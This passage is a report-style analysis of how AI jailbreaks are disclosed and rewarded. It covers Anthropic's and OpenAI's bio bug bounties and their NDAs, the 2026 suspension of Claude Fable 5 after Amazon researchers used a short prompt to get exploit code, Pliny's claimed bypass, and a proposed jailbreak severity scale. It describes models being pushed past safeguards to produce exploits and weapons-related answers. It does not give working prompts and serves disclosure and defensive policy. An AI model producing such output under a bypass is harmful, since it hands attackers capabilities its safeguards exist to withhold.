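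### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic runs its bounties through HackerOne to test its Constitutional Classifiers. To train these classifiers, Anthropic writes a list of what is allowed and forbidden, and Claude generates many examples of both.

Anthropic announced the first of these bounties in the summer of 2024, offering up to $15,000 for breaking an unreleased prototype. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to find one, and none succeeded. However, the prototype also refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run, which makes the result less impressive.

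Anthropic then let the public attack an improved version from 3 to 10 February 2025, using eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000, named them, and described the most successful strategies in general terms. Attacking the demo was easier than attacking a real system because participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

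In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) raised the top reward to $25,000 for a short round on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* has no end date and covers the company's most advanced model. Anyone can apply, but Anthropic chooses whom to admit. Participants get free access to a test version of the model and a set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic pays according to how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, and decides what qualifies by its "sole criteria and discretion".

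Anthropic gives no results on the programme's page. In a later announcement about a new generation of classifiers, it reported 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts, which revealed one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. It did not say how much of that testing came from the bounty.

### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened on 17 July 2025 and covered only ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the agent to answer all ten of its biology and chemistry questions from a new conversation, and $10,000 to the first team to do this with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) had the same rewards, but the prompt also had to avoid triggering moderation.

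The next round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), was narrower, covering only GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, the company's coding agent. It had five questions, all on biology, and no separate prize for using several prompts. Halving the number of questions can make success much more likely. A prompt with a 90% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, has a 35% chance of working on all ten but a 59% chance of working on all five. The five questions may have been harder, though.

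On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. It said the programme would cover its leading models "starting with GPT‑5.6 and going forward", which should include GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. Outsiders cannot easily confirm this, because OpenAI said it would communicate changes of scope to its researchers.

| Company | Period | Target | Entry | Questions | Top reward |
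|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Announced summer 2024 | Prototype classifiers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | By invitation | 10 | $15,000 |
| Anthropic | 3–10 February 2025 | Improved classifiers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Public | 8 | $20,000 |
| Anthropic | Until 18 May 2025 | Unreleased classifiers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | By invitation | Not stated | $25,000 |
| Anthropic | Since 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, later the newest model | By application | Not stated | $35,000 (May 2026) |
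| OpenAI | From July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | By application or invitation | 10 | $25,000 |
| OpenAI | From September 2025 | GPT-5 | By application or invitation | 10 | $25,000 |
| OpenAI | April–July 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex | By application or invitation | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| OpenAI | Since July 2026 | GPT-5.6 onwards | By application | Not stated | $50,000 |

OpenAI reports no results from earlier rounds in any of its four announcements. The safeguards section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes tests by four private firms and by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, but does not mention the bounty. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions external jailbreak testing but not the bounty. These documents therefore do not show whether anyone has won the main prize. OpenAI may have doubled it because nobody had won it, or because too few good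 researchers were applying.

OpenAI and Anthropic now limit their bounties to biology, so a jailbreak that produced only chemical weapons instructions would not clearly qualify for either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both programmes as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which was true of some earlier rounds.

### What participants may not disclose

Participants in Anthropic's programme may tell others that it exists and that they are in it. Without express permission, they may not disclose any jailbreaks ("even resolved ones"), the test questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models they tested, or the names of other participants. Anthropic may keep, share and publish anything participants submit, indefinitely.

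OpenAI's terms are shorter. The NDA for its first three rounds covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". For the ongoing programme, OpenAI says only that participants will sign an NDA.

Neither company mentions an end date for this restriction, so it is not an embargo in the usual sense. Years after the company blocks a jailbreak, the participant who found it could still be unable to publish an account of it or show it to a prospective employer.

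Anthropic takes a very different position in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities and asks only to coordinate the timing. It also says it will "never attempt to restrict" reports of similar vulnerabilities to other services. But the policy does not cover adversarial testing of models, so a bounty participant probably could not rely on either promise.

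### A jailbreak that works on three companies' models

Anthropic summarises the terms of its agreement on its programme page but does not reproduce the agreement there. It is therefore only partly clear what a researcher who has signed it may still tell CERT/CC about a universal jailbreak that works on Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini.

The researcher can mention the bounty and their own participation, but cannot pass on the test questions or anything they learned about the classifiers through the programme.

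It is unclear how far Anthropic's ban covers the jailbreak itself. On a broad reading, it covers any jailbreak the researcher submits, even one that also works on other companies' models, so the researcher would need Anthropic's consent to tell CERT/CC anything about the method. On a narrower reading, it covers only what the jailbreak does to Claude, so the researcher could test the method on ChatGPT and Gemini and send CERT/CC those results without mentioning Claude. CERT/CC would quite likely try the method on Claude anyway, since it has listed other jailbreaks as working on many services and has not signed Anthropic's agreement. Anthropic might still suspect the researcher of a breach when CERT/CC got in touch.

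Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is legally ambiguous whether a participant may report such a jailbreak to a second developer. Elsewhere in the same article, they say without qualification that the agreements prevent this indefinitely, but the published terms do not establish this. OpenAI's wording also leaves it unclear whether a test on Gemini counts as one of the "findings" of its programme.

A researcher who reports to CERT/CC before signing the confidentiality agreement does not breach it. One who reports after signing may still have a defence if they found the jailbreak before joining, since confidentiality agreements often exempt what the signer already knew. That defence would be much weaker if they found the jailbreak using the free test access.

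The safest course is therefore to contact CERT/CC and all three developers first and apply for a bounty later, but the researcher could then lose the reward. Anthropic pays only for "novel" jailbreaks and doesn't say whether one already reported to CERT/CC would count. CERT/CC also publishes after 45 days by default, while bounty participants have to stay silent. Before signing, the researcher could instead ask Anthropic for written permission to tell CERT/CC and the other affected developers. If Anthropic refused, the researcher would at least know that accepting the bounty's terms meant not reporting the jailbreak to them.

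The bounties discourage researchers from reporting a jailbreak more widely. A jailbreak that qualified for both could earn up to $85,000, if the first company's agreement allowed the researcher to enter the second company's program. CERT/CC pays nothing, and Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty. Researchers therefore have less financial reason to tell Google than OpenAI or Anthropic, even though Gemini is just as exposed as their models.

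Anthropic could warn other developers itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has arranged for members to share such information. They ask the Forum to publish how much members use the arrangement. Until it does, a participant who stays silent can only hope that the company has passed the jailbreak on.

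### Why the companies want confidentiality

Anyone can use a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it, and with biological weapons the damage could be severe and irreversible. Repairing the classifier does not remove instructions that someone has already saved. The test questions are also sensitive, because they indicate which information the company most wants to protect.

A jailbreak may also be worth keeping private after it is fixed. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its GPT-5.6 testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. If biological safeguards have the same weakness, a detailed account of a blocked jailbreak could help someone find another.

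Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that this justifies secrecy about working prompts and dangerous answers. They would let researchers describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the jailbreak or a reasonable period has passed. They also want exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. That seems a better balance than a permanent ban. It is also close to what Anthropic did after the February demo, when it took three days to publish the general strategies that had worked. Anthropic had less to lose because the demo used a temporary test system, but such broad descriptions would be unlikely to reveal much about a deployed system either.

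### Self-graded results and no appeal

Each company decides whether a jailbreak of its own model deserves a reward, and Anthropic grades jailbreaks with an internal rubric. Neither company mentions an appeals process on its programme page. Cattell and colleagues proposed a scheme that would let a finder appeal a rejection to an independent panel.

The February demo gives a rare view of how much the outcome depends on the judge. Four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic ruled that two of them had not used universal jailbreaks. That seems reasonable, because a universal jailbreak should work on new questions with little adjustment, and a person who attacks each question separately has not found one. But the borderline case was evidently hard to classify, and $20,000 depended on the decision.

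The automated grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run, and it regraded the two participants who had passed seven questions but not the eighth. This was a fair response, but outsiders know about the problem only because Anthropic chose to publish it. In the ongoing programmes, a participant who thought the company had graded a jailbreak wrongly could not show anyone the evidence.

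Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a motive to grade submissions harshly, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. There is no public evidence that either company has rejected a valid submission for this reason. Both have published embarrassing results, including Anthropic's successful universal jailbreak and those the UK institute found in GPT-5.6. The main problem is that outsiders cannot check the grading. If a company announced that no participant had found a universal jailbreak, any participant who disagreed would have signed away the right to explain why.

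Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has a more basic objection. She asks why anyone would agree to secrecy "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them" (quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave), and points out that the work may go unpaid. In the February demo, 335 of the 339 participants got nothing, and the $55,000 awarded comes to about $15 for each hour participants spent. Under OpenAI's original terms, only the first universal jailbreak earned the full reward.

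Moussouris's objection is strongest for people who already have a jailbreak, because they give the company something valuable and also agree to stay silent. It is weaker for people who join to get free access, test questions and a chance to be paid.

The NDAs may deter some researchers from applying. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, Hacker News users complained that the NDA silenced participants and left them without recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. One wrote that the subject was well within their interests but that an NDA was "a lot to ask". A few forum comments cannot show how many capable people decided not to apply. Anthropic requires no NDA in its separate, unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5, so it evidently does not consider one essential for every jailbreak.

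### Is there anywhere else to report one?

Barton-Cooper and Gleve write that a researcher whom the bounty programmes reject, or who won't accept permanent silence, "has nowhere to safely disclose" such a jailbreak directly to developers. For Anthropic, this is at least an overstatement.

Anthropic's help page *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks that draw out information related to biological threats. The page was online in January 2026, about seven months before Barton-Cooper and Gleave published their article, and mentioned no application or NDA. When Anthropic began accepting public reports in May 2025, it asked for jailbreaks that people had found on social media and other public platforms. On the help page, it asked for jailbreaks "that you've identified", which would include a researcher's own.

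The form may no longer be open. The May 2025 announcement was still on Anthropic's website in November 2026, which suggests that the company had not withdrawn the offer but does not prove that the form works or that anyone reads the submissions.

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic also welcomes reports of jailbreaks on any subject by email to its user safety address, and asks for enough detail to reproduce them. A researcher with a chemical weapons jailbreak could report it there, even though the form covers only biology.

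Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim is more convincing if the emphasis is on "safely". Anthropic thanks people for their help on the help page but does not promise a reply, a reward, a date for a fix or protection from legal action. In the disclosure policy, it promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to sue researchers who follow the rules, but only for technical vulnerabilities in its systems, and the policy excludes adversarial testing of models. A researcher who used the form or the address might therefore get no more response than Barton-Cooper got from xAI, and could in principle lose their account for having tested the model.

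The claim is also more accurate for OpenAI, whose public safety bounty only refers people with jailbreaks to the private campaigns. The feedback form OpenAI offered in 2024 would be a poor place to report a jailbreak that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Anthropic's form has a clear advantage over the bounty for a researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models, because the help page doesn't restrict telling anyone else, although the form itself may have further terms. The researcher could report to Anthropic, the other developers and CERT/CC on the same day, but would give up a reward of up to $35,000.

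## Claude Fable 5: a jailbreak report that reached the government

Kuszmar contacted CISA and the FBI about Time Bandit in 2024 and got no help from either. On a Thursday night in June 2026, Amazon told officials in Washington about a jailbreak its researchers had found in Anthropic's newest public model. By late Friday, nobody could use the model.

### From release to suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, especially against cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using powerful models to secure software. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government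 several times about the planned release of Fable 5 and that officials had not objected.

Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. Eastern time call in which officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and would not elaborate on the threat. Fortune (2026), which interviewed more than half a dozen people on various sides, reported that the administration told Anthropic to either fix the jailbreak or remove the models. Ninety minutes is hardly enough time to train and test a new classifier, so in practice Anthropic could only remove the models.

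The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after that deadline. It used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. US companies had not previously needed approval to release a model, and one person told Axios that the episode had created "a de-facto licensing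 regime".

### How the report reached the government

The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke by phone to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Axios does not name them, and it is unclear whether they had found anything themselves or were passing on Amazon's concern.

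Amazon has said very little. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI adviser, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had found the jailbreak, according to Spokes Wiki's *US export-control ban on Anthropic models (June 2026)*, a compilation of press reports. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, so it stood to lose money from a suspension. This makes it less likely that Amazon was simply trying to hurt a competitor, although it also develops its own models.

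None of these accounts mentions CERT/CC, its sponsor CISA, or any other coordinator. An executive order of 2 June had provided for a federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, but the order was only ten days old. Press reports may have missed a coordinator's involvement, but less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the directive, which left a coordinator little time to act. If Amazon had reported the jailbreak to CERT/CC on 11 June, the default publication date would have been 26 July, more than three weeks after Fable 5 came back.

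It is also unclear whether Amazon told Anthropic before it told the government. On 12 June Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence, but it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the directive. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access "rather than dismissing as isolated". Anthropic had evidently heard about the bypass before the directive, though perhaps only hours before. If Amazon had reported the bypass privately and Anthropic had dismissed it, going to an outside authority would be fairly normal. If Amazon called the government first, Anthropic never got the private period that coordinated disclosure is supposed to give a developer.

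A coordinator could have tried to reproduce the bypass and put both companies' positions in writing. But CERT/CC can apply real pressure only by publishing, which would have been the wrong response to a jailbreak that really gave the public a powerful hacking tool. The government could act immediately, but it used a rule about foreign nationals on a problem unrelated to nationality.

### What the bypass produced

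The fullest technical account is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), though the company had an obvious interest in minimising the problem. According to that account, prompts from Amazon's researchers led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty expert who objected to secrecy agreements. She told Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, that the prompt had three words. She also said she was the only outside expert to read the report, according to Lyons (2026) in *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*.

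Moussouris did not consider it a jailbreak. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask, and that all AI models need to answer them if defenders are to keep up with attackers. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the research. Her opinion carries some weight because she has criticised AI companies' reporting programmes, but Anthropic chose her to read the report, and nobody has published it for others to check.

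Anthropic ran its own comparison and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models it tested on the one exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced it. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos and "only involved routine defensive cybersecurity work".

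That comparison is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique, because Anthropic did not describe trying the same request on code with flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The comparison does not show whether the bypass could bring out that ability on a harder target. Anthropic also did not say how many attempts the weaker models needed or how much help they had in finding the right part of the code.

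The exploit demonstration is awkward for Anthropic. In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and it first mentioned the demonstration in its account of 30 June. A few days later it published a list of activities that Fable 5 should block, which included exploit development, and wrote that "we block the automatic generation of exploits". The demonstration looks like something the safeguards should have stopped, although defenders also write such demonstrations, for example to confirm that a flaw is real, and this one was evidently easy to produce.

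The officials were apparently less concerned with these particular vulnerabilities than with the model behind them. One told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats because they did not reach the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do the same work therefore did not fully address the government's worry that a simple request had bypassed the safeguards on a very capable model. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that chief executive Dario Amodei argued in calls with officials that the bypass was narrow and did not defeat the safeguards as a whole.

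### A classifier that blocks more than the jailbreak

Anthropic had expected narrow jailbreaks. Fable 5's classifiers have a "safety margin", so they deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless to miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It argues that a minor jailbreak gets an answer only to a request inside the margin, while a universal one opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour. On this view, Amazon's researchers got answers to requests inside the margin, but not to the dangerous requests that the classifiers mainly exist to block.

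Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. If 1% of independent attempts got through, someone would need about 70 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. That many attempts might attract attention, because Anthropic monitors use of the model and keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.

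When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had just shown that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities. The user may therefore get much the same answer, so the fix does little to withhold what Amazon's researchers had obtained. Its value, if it has any, is to stop people from using the same request to reach abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

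Anthropic says that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gives no false-positive rate to compare with the 99%. The bypass resembled an everyday programming request, so a filter that catches nearly every instance of it will probably catch a lot of ordinary work too. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* noted that questions remained about the tighter safeguards and how anyone would assess the next jailbreak.

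The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards before the department lifted the controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's description, but if CAISI did think this about the old safeguards as well, it is hard to see why the suspension was necessary.

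FAR.AI, the testing organisation that Gleave runs, compared how well the safeguards of four leading models held up against requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and estimates that one would cost an attacker more than $14,000. FAR.AI published this on 29 July, after the model's return, so it probably tested the strengthened version, and its result is weak evidence of how safe Fable 5 was on 12 June.

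### Pliny's claim was a separate matter

A well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator also said he had bypassed Fable 5 in the week of its release. He claimed to have used several AI agents to get answers on sensitive cyber and chemistry topics, and he posted what he said was the model's system prompt. Anthropic disputed that the posts proved a real jailbreak, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

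Pliny's method got past the model's refusals in conversation but did not disable the separate classifiers, according to OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* (2026), a summary of SecurityWeek's reporting. If so, it was still a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, since refusal training is a safeguard, but it may not have given access to the most dangerous material. OffSeq added the summary to its database on the morning of 12 June, hours before the directive. The accounts of the suspension attribute it to Amazon's report, not to Pliny's posts.

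Pliny published his claim, and Amazon took its report to the government. Neither route gave Anthropic an agreed period to test the finding and respond before the consequences began.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. When it redeployed Fable 5, it proposed a scale that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It published a fuller draft a few days later as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale covers only cyberattacks, and scores a jailbreak on four axes:

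| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
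| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

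Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different kinds of expertise. Capability gain depends on whether the model's answers would help someone who already knows how to attack computers, while ease of weaponization depends on whether the attacker has to be good at prompting. A jailbreak that takes weeks of delicate prompting but produces expert attack code would score high for capability gain and low for ease. Anthropic also lowers the capability score if many of the outputs are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones.

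The scorer adds up the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), one of Anthropic's examples of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

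If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Without this rule, a well-known jailbreak that got a model to repeat textbook material on many subjects could score points for being broad, easy and public, even though it gave attackers nothing new. Mitchell gives an example, a simple database attack from common tutorials, which Anthropic rates CJS-0. Scoring continues after a zero for breadth, because a single vulnerability can be enough to do great damage.

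The calculated level is a floor. Scorers may raise it if they think the formula understates the danger, but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it:

- a particular output is dangerous enough to demand a response by itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software;
- no fix is likely soon, because the jailbreak exploits something fundamental to the model;
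- the jailbreak is much more dangerous in combination with other unfixed problems.

The floor is a sensible precaution when a developer scores jailbreaks of its own model, because the developer cannot calculate a high score and then argue for a lower one. But the floor applies only after someone has scored the four axes, and a developer that wanted a low result could end the process before then by scoring capability gain as zero.

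### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in very widely used logging software. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on a huge number of machines.

Suppose a jailbreak had enabled a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when, in Anthropic's example, no other tool or model could. The capability gain would have been large. But if the technique found only this vulnerability, it would score zero for breadth, and the total might seem too low for such a dangerous discovery. Scorers could then raise the level, because Anthropic's first reason for doing so covers outputs like Log4Shell.

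If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds Log4Shell, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects the vulnerability, so the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but the attacker now has better ways to find the vulnerability without it.

By the same reasoning, Amazon's bypass, which led the government to shut down a model for 18 days, would probably be rated CJS-0, the lowest rating on the scale. It needed only one short prompt and was widely known after a week of headlines, so it would score very high for ease and discoverability. But if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report, the capability gain was zero and those scores do not count.

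Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a reasonable way to measure what it adds, but it can understate the addition when the jailbreak works on many companies' models. If a rival's jailbroken model counts as an existing tool, each developer can say the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new. Inception could then have scored zero on all eight services, even though fixing it on all eight would have hindered attackers. A coordinator would do better to compare the jailbreak with what attackers could do if every affected developer fixed it.

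### How it differs from CVSS

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's proposal as explicitly modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities. FIRST, a US-based non-profit association of incident response teams, owns CVSS, now in version 4.0. CVSS runs from 0 to 10, and its five ratings, from none to critical, have the same names as those in Anthropic's proposal.

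CVSS and the CJS scale both rate how easy an attack is and how much it achieves. CVSS suits jailbreaks badly because it counts only damage to computer systems. The CJS scale measures what the attacker gains, so it is a much better fit for a chatbot that helps someone attack a third party's network.

CVSS and CJS also treat time differently. Log4Shell still has the maximum CVSS score of 10, even though scanners can now detect it, because an unpatched machine is as vulnerable as ever. A CJS level can fall as other models improve, so anyone who quotes one should give the date and name the tools the scorer used for comparison. CVSS lets organisations adjust a score up or down for their own systems and for whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whereas scorers can only adjust a CJS level upwards from its calculated floor.

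Anyone with the details of a vulnerability can usually recalculate its CVSS score. CJS scores are harder to recalculate because capability gain depends on tests of several models and an expert's view of the results. Intigriti, a bug bounty company, thinks CVSS is still the right tool for many AI security findings but that AI safety needs something more specific to each customer. The CJS scale instead tries to give the whole industry one measure.

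### A developer that grades itself

The most obvious objection to the scale is that Anthropic drafted it just after a dispute about one of its own models. Its most important axis also matches the company's main argument in that dispute, that other models could do the same. The axis could still be right, and security specialists would probably have included something like it anyway. But a government that disagreed with Anthropic on 12 June would have little reason to accept a rating Anthropic had calculated with its own formula. Anthropic's partners are not neutral either, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell AI models.

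Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want other developers to join the work and extend it to other catastrophic risks. But a published scale only partly addresses their complaint about self-grading. Outsiders can now see what the developer is supposed to consider and can object if a score looks wrong, but they usually cannot see the outputs that led to it. An outside check of the Amazon report would mean letting someone other than Anthropic or Amazon examine the vulnerabilities and repeat the comparison with weaker models.

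A jailbreak scores zero on discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and full marks if it is public. This fairly reflects the immediate risk, but a developer who uses the scale to decide what to fix first may take longer to fix a jailbreak reported privately than one posted online. A coordinator could correct for this by scoring the jailbreak as if it were already public, since it normally will be by the end of the embargo.

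Anthropic has described its planned response only for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that people are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banking systems. It would start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed the severity. It is also creating a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Someone who finds a CJS-2 or CJS-3 jailbreak would still have no date for a fix.

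### The HackerOne programme

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Finders may publish their work after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and they are explicitly allowed to report the same jailbreak to other affected developers. This permission does not clearly cover reports to CERT/CC, but without a non-disclosure agreement, little prevents them.

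The programme doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it "uncompensated", and Anthropic mentions no reward in either of its announcements. It is separate from Anthropic's paid biology bounty, which also runs on HackerOne. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, Anthropic itself has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market. An unpaid programme does nothing to reduce that risk, though it suits people who mainly want a fix and public credit.

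Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones because it came under more pressure over them, not because the risk is lower. The timing supports this, since Anthropic announced the programme on the day the government lifted the controls. But there is also a decent argument for treating the two differently, because defenders can patch a software vulnerability once it is revealed but have no comparable way to protect people from a biological weapon.

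"Coordinated" timing also leaves room for disagreement. If a finder reports to both Anthropic and CERT/CC, CERT/CC could apply its 45-day default while Anthropic asks for more time. The programme is also narrow, and a jailbreak that makes Fable 5 explain how to produce a nerve agent or help with ordinary fraud does not belong there.

### Since July

The scale has begun to spread beyond Anthropic and its Glasswing partners. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft. OpenAI belongs to the Forum but was not among the partners Anthropic named in June. A common standard therefore looks more likely now, though it would still be written by the companies whose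 models it grades.

Finders may not have noticed much improvement. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek article published on 5 December that draws on IEEE Spectrum, describes a researcher who reported two Claude jailbreaks to Anthropic. Anthropic marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market listing, he retried one, which he calls Inception, and says the same prompts still worked. He also says Anthropic did not answer his reports.

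The article's summary does not name the researcher, but Inception is the jailbreak that Kuszmar reported to CERT/CC in 2025. CERT/CC's note from that April still lists Anthropic's status as "Unknown", so the public record contains neither Anthropic's claim to have fixed the problem nor the researcher's evidence that it had not. Anthropic's new programme may not help him either, because it accepts only cyber jailbreaks and his produced instructions for drugs, firebombs and uranium enrichment.

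## Coordination centres in Britain, the European Union and Japan

CERT/CC's form accepts reports about any vendor, so finders in Europe and Asia can presumably use it too. But they may prefer a body in their own country, which answers to their government and may have closer links with local companies. Britain has published advice on jailbreak reports, and the EU and Japan have general procedures that might cover them. There seems to be no published case of a British or EU coordinator handling a jailbreak of a commercial chatbot.

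### The British post on safeguard bypasses

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. On 2 September 2025, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute published a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, on how far cybersecurity methods can reduce the risks of generative AI. Kate S, an NCSC technical director, and Robert Kirk, a research scientist at the institute, wrote the post. *From bugs to bypasses* calls jailbreaks "safeguard bypasses".

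They argued that outside reports make ordinary software more secure and could do the same for safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. A developer tests its safeguards before release, but people keep inventing new jailbreaks afterwards, and a standing programme lets the developer hear about them. In their post, they welcomed the bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently opened, and hoped such programmes would involve more of the security community, give researchers practice and encourage responsible disclosure. The "public disclosure" in the magazine's headline means inviting the public to report jailbreaks, not publishing them.

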